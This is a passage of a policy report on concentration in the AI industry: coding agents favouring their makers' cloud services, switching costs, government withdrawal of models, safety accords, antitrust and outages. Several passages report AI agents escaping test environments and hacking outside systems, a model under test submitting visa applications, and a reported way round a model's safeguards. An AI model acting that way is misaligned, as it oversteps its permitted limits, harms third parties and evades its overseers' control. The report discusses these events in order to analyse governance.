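When the models answered a single prompt, six of the ten showed a statistically significant preference for those services. The largest gap was 18.8 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap grew to 39.2 points when that model worked as an agent and built a ten-file project. All seven affiliated models tested as agents showed some preference for those services. Listing the alternatives in the prompt didn't reliably reduce the preference.

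Early choices also affected later ones. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, it chose Google 90.3% of the time in four later files that did unrelated jobs. Some consistency is sensible, since using one company means one bill and one set of credentials. But of the five affiliated models that Catal and colleagues could compare with the controls, four kept to their first choice more often than the controls did, by 30 to 47 percentage points.

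These results don't show that any company intended the bias, and a developer who reads the code can ask for a different service. Catal and colleagues also didn't measure the cost of switching. But a company that stops using Gemini could still have a product that runs on Google's database, so its choice of model can make it dependent on a cloud through the services the agent picks. AI coding tools may therefore increase the amount of software that needs moving between clouds, even if, as the CMA expects, they make each move cheaper.

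Klotz (2026) points out in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* that companies that build software with AI instead of buying it own the code but still depend on outside AI infrastructure.

The provider may even become a competitor. The coding app Cursor relied largely on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic then released a competing product, Claude Code, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*. Cursor has survived so far, and Brookings cites an estimate that Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot have roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools.

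### Trying new models and keeping old ones

Much of the evidence on what customers do comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. Developers can switch models there without signing a new contract or learning a new provider's system. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. Use of three new models rose quickly on release and began to stabilise within a few weeks.

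A new model can gain users quickly without drawing customers from other providers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced the company's earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without any obvious fall in the use of similar models, so much of that use was probably new.

Fradkin also found that popular apps used models from several providers at the same time, which is called multi-homing. In the coding apps Cline and Roo Code, the most used model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although it cost more than twice as much per input token as Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored lower on a coding benchmark. Customers might have stayed with Claude because it was better in ways the benchmark missed, because they trusted the brand, or because the apps worked better with it. The figures can't separate these reasons. They also combine all the users of an app, so each user may have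 relied on a single model.

Data on individual firms suggest that most rely mainly on one model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most firms using more than one model gave over 90% of their work to a single model, which looks more like experimenting than keeping a second supplier ready. The firm-level data came from Microsoft Azure, where OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used, so a firm that used two models may still have depended on one developer.

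*Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy report, gives a more optimistic picture, in which business customers use several providers at once, probably because they are wary of lock-in. Both descriptions can be true. A firm that has a small account with a second provider has less to set up if it wants to leave its main one, but it would still need to move and test over 90% of its work. A backup that handles 2% of requests may also fail when it suddenly receives all of them.

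The leading models change quickly. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use, and none had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year. This is better evidence of contestability than one Claude model replacing another, since the leading developer changed as well as the leading model. But customers who chose OpenRouter probably wanted to be able to switch, so a company with a direct contract may switch much less readily.

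Even on OpenRouter, customers don't all choose the cheapest host. Demirer and colleagues found that prices varied widely among companies hosting the same open-weight model. They estimated that a 10% price cut would raise a host's use by only slightly more than 10% in the short run. If customers saw the hosts as interchangeable and could switch without effort, a price cut should attract far more business. Some hosts are faster, which explains part of the price difference. The estimate is uncertain because prices may also respond to demand.

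### Paying more to stay and moving to save money

Taboga reports a study of OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, in which closed models, mostly American, handled about 80% of tokens. Open models achieved about 90% of the closed models' performance. Taboga describes the closed models as around six times as expensive, although the average prices given, $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, differ by a factor of eight. The study estimated that moving suitable work to open models could save the world economy about $25 billion a year.

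Taboga interprets the extra payment as the price of reliability, integration and avoiding a migration, but the data don't show how much each contributes. Changing model is technically easy on OpenRouter, so the work of connecting to a new provider can't explain much of the extra payment there. Customers may be paying for the last 10% of performance, which could be worth a great deal if a wrong answer is expensive. They may also not want to repeat their tests.

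More recent figures suggest that many customers are less attached to American models than this implies. Taboga estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. But total traffic grew from about 0.5 trillion to 58 trillion tokens a week over the same period, and traffic to these closed models grew nearly fortyfold, so their share could have fallen this far without any customers leaving if most new work went to other models.

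Some customers did switch providers. Lindy, a startup, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. If a company spends $5 million a year on a model and can save 80% by moving, it recovers a migration cost of $1 million in three months. A company that spends $50,000 a year saves only $40,000 at the same rate, so it needs two and a half years to recover a migration cost of $100,000, and the new model may be obsolete by then. Small deployers can therefore be more locked in than large ones, even though they have less to move.

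### The layer that is hardest to leave

Most deployers would probably find it harder to switch cloud provider than to switch model. Fewer than 1% of UK cloud customers changed provider each year, whereas the list of most popular models on OpenRouter changed completely within ten months. These figures measure different things, and the OpenRouter figure comes from customers who had already chosen a marketplace built for switching. But the gap is very large, and a plausible explanation is that a cloud may hold a company's databases, logins and running software, while a model takes in text and returns text.

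The difficulty of switching models is less clear for companies that run agents. The more tools an agent can use, the more the company has to reconnect and test, so changing models may become as difficult as changing cloud providers. The difficulty of switching chips affects developers and cloud companies more than deployers, who seldom write code for chips themselves. OpenAI's plan to buy Google's chips suggests that very large buyers can overcome even that barrier.

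### Leaving over safety

None of these studies measured whether customers leave a provider because of safety. Lindy moved to save money, and the OpenRouter data show which models people used but not why. Taboga reports that hospitals, banks and public bodies require assurances about a provider's data handling and liability. These requirements show that some customers consider certain risks when choosing a provider, but not that they would leave one that became careless. Taboga also mentions a 2026 case in which an earlier version of Moonshot's Kimi disclosed one user's CV to a stranger, but gives no figures on whether customers left.

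OpenRouter's public usage data would allow at least a rough test of whether customers leave a model after a serious safety failure. A researcher could pick the dates on which developers disclosed such failures and compare the change in use of the affected models with the change for similar models over the same weeks. The test would have to leave out weeks with major releases, which could hide any effect. If use didn't fall, customers might not have cared about the failure, might not have heard about it, or might have been unable to leave. Asking a sample of them would help to separate these explanations.

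## Case reports: government oversight and company agreements in AI

If customers rarely leave a provider over safety, then safety depends heavily on government oversight and agreements between developers. Both should be easier when there are only a few companies. In 2026, the US government made one developer withdraw two models, the EU gained the power to fine developers, and leading companies signed joint safety pledges. Some of this happened very quickly, but no agreement so far limits how fast the companies develop AI.

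### Two models withdrawn in one evening

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order calling for a voluntary system for reviewing the most capable models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordering this gave no details of the security concern.

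The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying, though CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

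Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read software and fix its flaws. The company replied that these flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could also find them. It had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the withdrawal was justified.

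Customers lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5, but could still use its older ones. Anthropic described Fable as a commercial model with hundreds of millions of users. On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The government dropped the licence requirement for both models in a letter dated 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

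A deployer's loss depended largely on whether it had already tested a substitute. The company in the earlier example needs 500 hours to test its 12 agents on a new model. Five people working 40 hours a week would finish in two and a half weeks, shortly before Fable returned.

The government could act so fast because Anthropic controlled access to both models. The number of developers mattered less, since the same letter would have worked if there had been fifty developers, as long as the one receiving it had not published its model's weights. Having few developers may still have helped officials notice the problem, because they had fewer models to watch.

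It is less clear that the intervention made anyone safer. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. But officials didn't immediately explain what had changed, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Critics suspected that the government acted because of its long dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government was using the law to hurt a company it disliked. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but argues that the secrecy and the dispute leave little reason to trust it. Anthropic itself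 wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### Access before release

The government also examines models before the public can use them. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. Under the June order, developers would voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release.

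The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. An article in Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed it without a statute, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt. OpenAI's next release showed that the government could get a similar result by asking. On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it didn't believe such a process should become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). The administration approved a broad launch about 12 days later.

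OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress therefore calls the system voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation is more sympathetic to the administration's technology policy, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the system as involuntary preapproval. In a small industry, the government can influence every leading developer by making an example of one.

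The administration reportedly finished its review framework in early August but didn't publish it. In September, a group of organisations urged the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In October, Conner still couldn't establish which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether developers may share their models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

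Secret rules are a particular problem for newcomers. An established developer can ask the officials it already deals with, but a startup may not know that its model needs a review. An article from the think tank AEI warns that licensing can become a "competitive moat that protects incumbents". The Center for American Progress describes a worse possibility, that a president could delay one developer's model and approve that of a competitor, perhaps one in which his family has invested. When there are only a few developers, one such decision could change who leads the market.

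### The European Commission's powers

The EU has taken much longer to reach a similar point. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

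The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of models that may pose systemic risks. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this group. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties apply to both open-weight and closed models, and to foreign companies that offer models in the EU.

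The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped from their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all admitted to such incidents. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies, possibly before the end of the month.

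The Act may not cover the agent hacks. Some lawyers point to its exemption for research, The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The Act generally doesn't apply to testing and development before a model goes on the market, but an agent that breaks out of a test can do damage before its developer has released anything. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has few companies to watch and can threaten them with strong penalties, but it has no authority over dangerous testing before release.

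The Commission is slower than the Commerce Department partly because it has to follow published procedures. Developers can read its rules in advance and challenge its decisions in court, which makes it harder for the Commission to punish a company for political reasons. But these procedures also make the Commission poorly suited to stopping a model that is already causing harm.

### An accord drafted in about a week

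The hacking incidents also increased pressure for action in the United States. On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea while talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before. He then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico.

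Six competitors went from an idea to a signed agreement in about a week. A small group can move that fast, but an agreement this modest doesn't require one. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September (White House, 2023). Those commitments included testing models before release, and five of the six signers of the 2026 accord had already made them.

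The accord is under 400 words long. Each company promises strong internal controls, a team to oversee them, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the audit reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch but didn't sign the accord, although OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their cloud services and Microsoft also develops its own models. Chinese developers are not part of it either.

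The accord originally had no timetable, but the White House published one on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out that timetable. The last column of the table adds what an outsider could check.

| Deadline | Each company's commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team exists |
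| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if published |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | The plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Only what the company publishes |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Whether the committee met, if the company discloses it |

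A company could meet every deadline without making a model safer. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and their reports go to the company's own board. Competitors may therefore never learn that a company has ignored its auditor, whereas in the repeated-game argument for small groups, companies keep a pact because the others will notice if they cheat.

The auditors' independence is also in doubt. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports concerns that some safety evaluators have close ties to the industry and share its investors and funders. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Models are also becoming harder to audit because they reveal less about how they reach their answers.

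The accord has no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked AFP who would punish a company that broke it, but also said that such codes can't simply be ignored. These codes may carry some legal weight in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers and has often done so over broken privacy promises. A developer that advertised an audit it never commissioned could face a similar case.

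The FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force that oversees the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). It then told developers to report such behaviour (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The government would learn more from prompt reports than from a promise to hire an auditor, provided that developers don't leave out embarrassing incidents.

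Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks. A week before the accord, more than 20 countries had called for compulsory testing and independent reviews. The United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not join them.

### The Paris Call

Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The companies promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

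Shared alerts would fill a gap in the White House accord by letting a developer fix a weakness before its own model caused the same problem. But the accord and the Paris Call don't cover all the same companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. If a Google agent found a new way out of a test environment, Google would have no duty under the Paris Call to warn OpenAI.

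The number of companies doesn't easily explain these omissions, since there are only a handful of leading American developers. The governments also failed to agree, and neither the United States nor China signed.

### Pacing the frontier

In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute published an essay about AI that could design its own successor, and raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate the pace of their progress, and has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that they could discuss safety.

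OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work needn't wait for a waiver. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". A developer that slows down on its own doesn't break antitrust law, but in Gan's model slowing down alone achieves far less than a rule that binds every developer.

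Antitrust law is a real obstacle to some kinds of agreement between AI developers. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. Their professional society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry couldn't escape the law by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement to delay new models on the grounds that racing is dangerous.

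Sharing test methods or incident reports is much easier to defend, since it needn't affect prices or release dates. But Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation may deter developers from useful joint testing and information sharing. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress create a safe harbour for such work, perhaps modelled on the existing exemption for cybersecurity information. Under that exemption, companies can warn each other about attacks but still can't fix prices.

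On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will need to show that the companies actually agreed, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Several executives may hold the same opinion independently. But successful antitrust plaintiffs in the United States can claim three times their losses, so even a weak case may make company lawyers cautious.

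In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to organise safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Their suspicion has some basis in theory, since the conditions that help a few companies keep a safety pact also help them keep prices high. A joint delay would also save each company the cost of developing its next model while customers kept paying for the current one.

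Most antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, developers would know in advance which kinds of cooperation the authorities accept, but they could still face private lawsuits like the subscribers' case. That risk is the best argument for a narrow exemption. Developers could strengthen that argument by naming a specific safety project that antitrust advice had stopped. A joint slowdown would be legally safer if governments set the limit, because companies that obey a law haven't made an agreement with each other.

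### Earlier promises and safety ratings

The 2023 White House commitments offer some evidence of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored the 15 original companies and Apple, which joined in 2024, on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

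A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because a developer may protect its weights well and have good reasons not to describe how. But if nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept the promise, the promise does little to reassure competitors. The White House accord has the same weakness unless companies publish what their auditors find.

The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, asks independent experts to grade developers. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and Z.ai) received a D or D−. None of the eight scored above a D for its plans to keep much more capable AI under control.

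Companies with more revenue don't clearly score better. Google, Meta and Alibaba had far more revenue than Anthropic or OpenAI at the time, but received lower grades. However, the three developers with the strongest models took the top three places. This may be because a lead gives developers room to be cautious, as the race models suggest. It may also be because leaders attract more scrutiny and so publish more, or because the experts had less information about Chinese companies.

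Eight companies are too few to separate these explanations. With a sample that small, a correlation between size and safety has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a fairly strong relationship could go undetected. The companies also influence each other, and three of the eight are Chinese. The grades measure policies and disclosures more than accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the best grades in 2025, both later admitted that their agents had hacked outside systems.

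### Who shapes the rules

Capture theory predicts that a few large companies will find it easier to influence their regulator. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies gain this influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer attention towards some problems and solutions and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews show how experts think influence works, but don't measure how often it changes a law.

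The White House accord is a clear example of agenda-setting. The head of one of the companies it covers wrote the first draft, and the result was self-regulation with auditors chosen by the companies. Trump also said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee it. Officials might not have written a stricter draft, though, since Trump promised on the same day not to limit AI development.

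Spending on lobbying favours companies that were already large. According to their federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as in 2023, while Meta spent about $24 million. Meta's figure covers every subject it lobbies on, including privacy and child safety, so we can't tell from it how much the company spent on AI. But a company with a large lobbying staff can assign those lobbyists to AI whenever it needs to.

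However, the developers don't always want the same rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a political group that opposes many state AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. The shared-interest argument depends on a few companies finding a joint position, but on this question they have spent heavily against each other. Politicians therefore get competing advice, although all of it still comes from the industry.

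### Models outside the agreements

Most of these arrangements cover American companies with closed models. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leading models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model on one widely used index on 3 December 2026. Moonshot had published the model's weights a month earlier.

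Moonshot is outside the agreements but still took a precaution. It removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). But the model's predecessor had scored 33%, so anyone who downloads the new model still gets a far more capable hacking tool. Neither Moonshot nor a government can withdraw it the way Anthropic withdrew Fable.

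The delay between the leaders and open-weight models limits what oversight of the leaders can achieve. If open-weight models are five months behind and a government blocks a dangerous closed model, people may be able to download one with similar abilities about five months later. Software companies can still use those months to find and fix the flaws that the model would exploit, but the government would need a different plan for the period after that.

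A joint slowdown faces the same limit. If the American developers all delayed their next models by three months, they would still be ahead of competitors five months behind them, but they could fall behind if they delayed by eight. They would have more time if Chinese developers learn partly by imitating American models, because the delay would then slow Chinese developers too. RANE warns that American restrictions could help Chinese companies develop models and sell them abroad.

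Mills reports that American developers are under pressure to stop customers from moving to open-weight models, which can be cheaper and which some people consider safer. Closed American models had lost much of their share of OpenRouter's traffic by mid-2026. If a safety rule makes American models slower or less useful, customers might therefore move some work to models the rule doesn't cover. Portability makes this easier, but it also protects deployers when a government suddenly withdraws a model.

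Governments have some ways to oversee these models. The AI Act applies to those on sale in the EU, wherever the developer is based. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though Trump said he saw little reason to cooperate while his country was ahead. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds only a narrow legal path for the federal government to regulate open-weight models in the United States.

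Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain. Chips are the obvious candidate. Restricting them could slow the development of new open-weight models, but it could not stop people from running models they have already downloaded.

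## Case reports: outages, shared errors and dependence on a few providers

An AI model can do harm by suddenly becoming unavailable, as well as by giving bad answers or helping a criminal. If many organisations depend on one provider, they all lose its model at once when it has an outage. Such a common-cause failure can also hit competing providers, because they may share a cloud, data centre or security service.

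### A hundred hospitals

Suppose a hundred hospitals use AI models to read scans, and each provider's model is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. With a single provider, all hundred hospitals lose their model for those 88 hours. With ten independent providers serving ten hospitals each, the chance that at least one provider is down is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, so some hospitals are without a model much more often. But the chance that all ten providers are down at once is 0.01¹⁰, so a total outage almost never happens.

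But the ten providers might all rent computing power from the same cloud. If cloud failures cause half of each provider's downtime, all hundred hospitals lose their models at once 0.5% of the time. Adding an eleventh provider on the same cloud would not reduce that figure.

| Arrangement | Average number of hospitals down | Some hospitals down | All hospitals down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1 | 1% of the time | 1% (88 hours a year) |
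| Ten independent providers | 1 | 9.6% | Almost never |
| Ten providers on one cloud | 1 | 5.4% | 0.5% (44 hours a year) |

Each hospital has the same downtime in all three cases, so it has no reason of its own to choose a less popular provider. But if only ten hospitals are without a model at once, they can send urgent scans to the other ninety, which is impossible when all hundred are without one. Hospitals benefit from variety as a group, but each may neglect it, much as developers neglect the losses their accidents cause one another.

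### Large outages since 2024

| Date | Service | Cause | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | CrowdStrike | Faulty software update | 78 minutes to withdraw it, days to repair computers | About 8.5 million Windows computers |
| October 2025 | Amazon Web Services | Defect in automated address records | 14.5 hours | ChatGPT, Snapchat, Venmo and many others |
| November 2025 | Cloudflare | Oversized file | Almost 6 hours | Thousands of websites, including X |
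| March 2026 | Amazon Web Services, Middle East | Drone strikes | Some data lost for good | Customers in Bahrain and the UAE |
| October 2026 | Google Cloud, London | Cable fault and misconfigured power controls | About 6 hours | Banks, courts and hospitals |
| November 2026 | Microsoft 365 | Hidden bug, extra traffic and missing servers | About 24 hours | 74 countries within an hour |

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that made Windows machines crash, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that fewer than 1% of Windows computers crashed, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. A supplier whose software runs on a small share of computers can still cause great damage if its customers run essential services.

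Amazon's October 2025 outage began with the system that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, one of its databases. According to InfoQ (2025), other software could no longer find the database, and Amazon services that relied on it failed, including the one that launches new servers. The original errors lasted less than three hours, but some customers still had connection problems the following afternoon, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

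During an Amazon Web Services outage, users lost access to ChatGPT and its competitor Perplexity at about the same time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). OpenAI then rented most of its computing power from companies other than Amazon, and it announced its large contract with Amazon two weeks after the outage. A chatbot can therefore depend on a cloud that doesn't run its model, perhaps for logins or through another supplier.

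Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. In November 2025 a change to one of its databases doubled the size of a file that helps it detect bots. Its systems copied the file to every machine in the network, where it exceeded a built-in limit and made the software fail, as its chief executive explained in a post quoted by Willison (2025). CyberInsider (2025) reports that the outage disrupted thousands of websites and services. Many users couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude, although they have different developers. ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

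Physical damage can also disable a backup. Amazon divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one. But InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the strikes on Bahrain damaged several zones at once, which was more than Amazon had designed its multi-zone services to withstand. Six months later, Amazon said it couldn't recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Customers with a copy in another part of the world still had their data.

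*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes most of the year's major incidents to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks. Attackers and governments can still interrupt a service, as when Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026. A single incident can also harm a hub that many competing companies use. In July 2026, an OpenAI system breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models and data.

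### How Microsoft's safeguards spread a failure

The Microsoft outage is the best documented of the 2026 failures, because Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) draws on the company's incident report. In July Microsoft updated the gateway servers that connect users to its online services. It introduced the update gradually, and nothing went wrong for more than three months. Its tests had used older, less powerful hardware, so they had missed a bug that made servers freeze under heavy load.

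About 15 hours before the main outage, the messaging service Teams had a problem and switched automatically to another gateway, which also handled Outlook's email. An unrelated fault had already removed nearly 14% of that gateway's servers, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic even before the extra load from Teams.

During a global Outlook outage, Microsoft's systems redirected users from frozen servers to healthy ones, which then froze as well. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, so with the same traffic, each remaining server would have faced over five times its usual load. Divisions between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate fault prevented this. When engineers restarted servers, the waiting traffic immediately froze them again, according to ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook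 outage* (2026).

Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, lists Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, among the services that failed. Haranas reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the affected customers, so a failure at a large supplier can also disrupt the companies that others might turn to as replacements.

The outages also differ in what would have prevented them. CrowdStrike sent its update to everyone at once, and the computers crashed immediately, so a trial on a few thousand machines would have revealed the error. Microsoft used a gradual rollout, but its bug appeared only when heavy traffic coincided with missing servers. Preventing that outage would have required load tests on the newest machines, or enough isolation between regions to stop the failure from spreading.

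### Three chatbots down together

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. Each has outages quite often, but it is unusual for all three to go down at once (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. ChatGPT's began at 14:43, and OpenAI introduced a fix at 15:17. For about half an hour, many customers couldn't rely on any of the three.

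Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, announced an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, 2026). But Anthropic mentioned only an "infrastructure issue", and no company has confirmed a link.

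OpenAI blamed a routing error, so the timing could have been a coincidence. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* counted 22 ChatGPT incidents in 12 months. If they occurred at random, the chance of one beginning in any given three and a half hours, roughly the length of Grok's outage, would be a little under 1%. But outages probably cluster in American working hours, when companies have more traffic and change more software. Customers switching from Claude and Grok could also have put more load on ChatGPT.

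Microsoft, Amazon and Cloudflare had reported no major incidents that morning, so the evidence for a single cause behind all three failures is weak. The cause hardly mattered to a deployer that used Claude and kept Grok as a backup. If the cause was in Memphis, that deployer was relying on one building despite having contracts with two competing developers.

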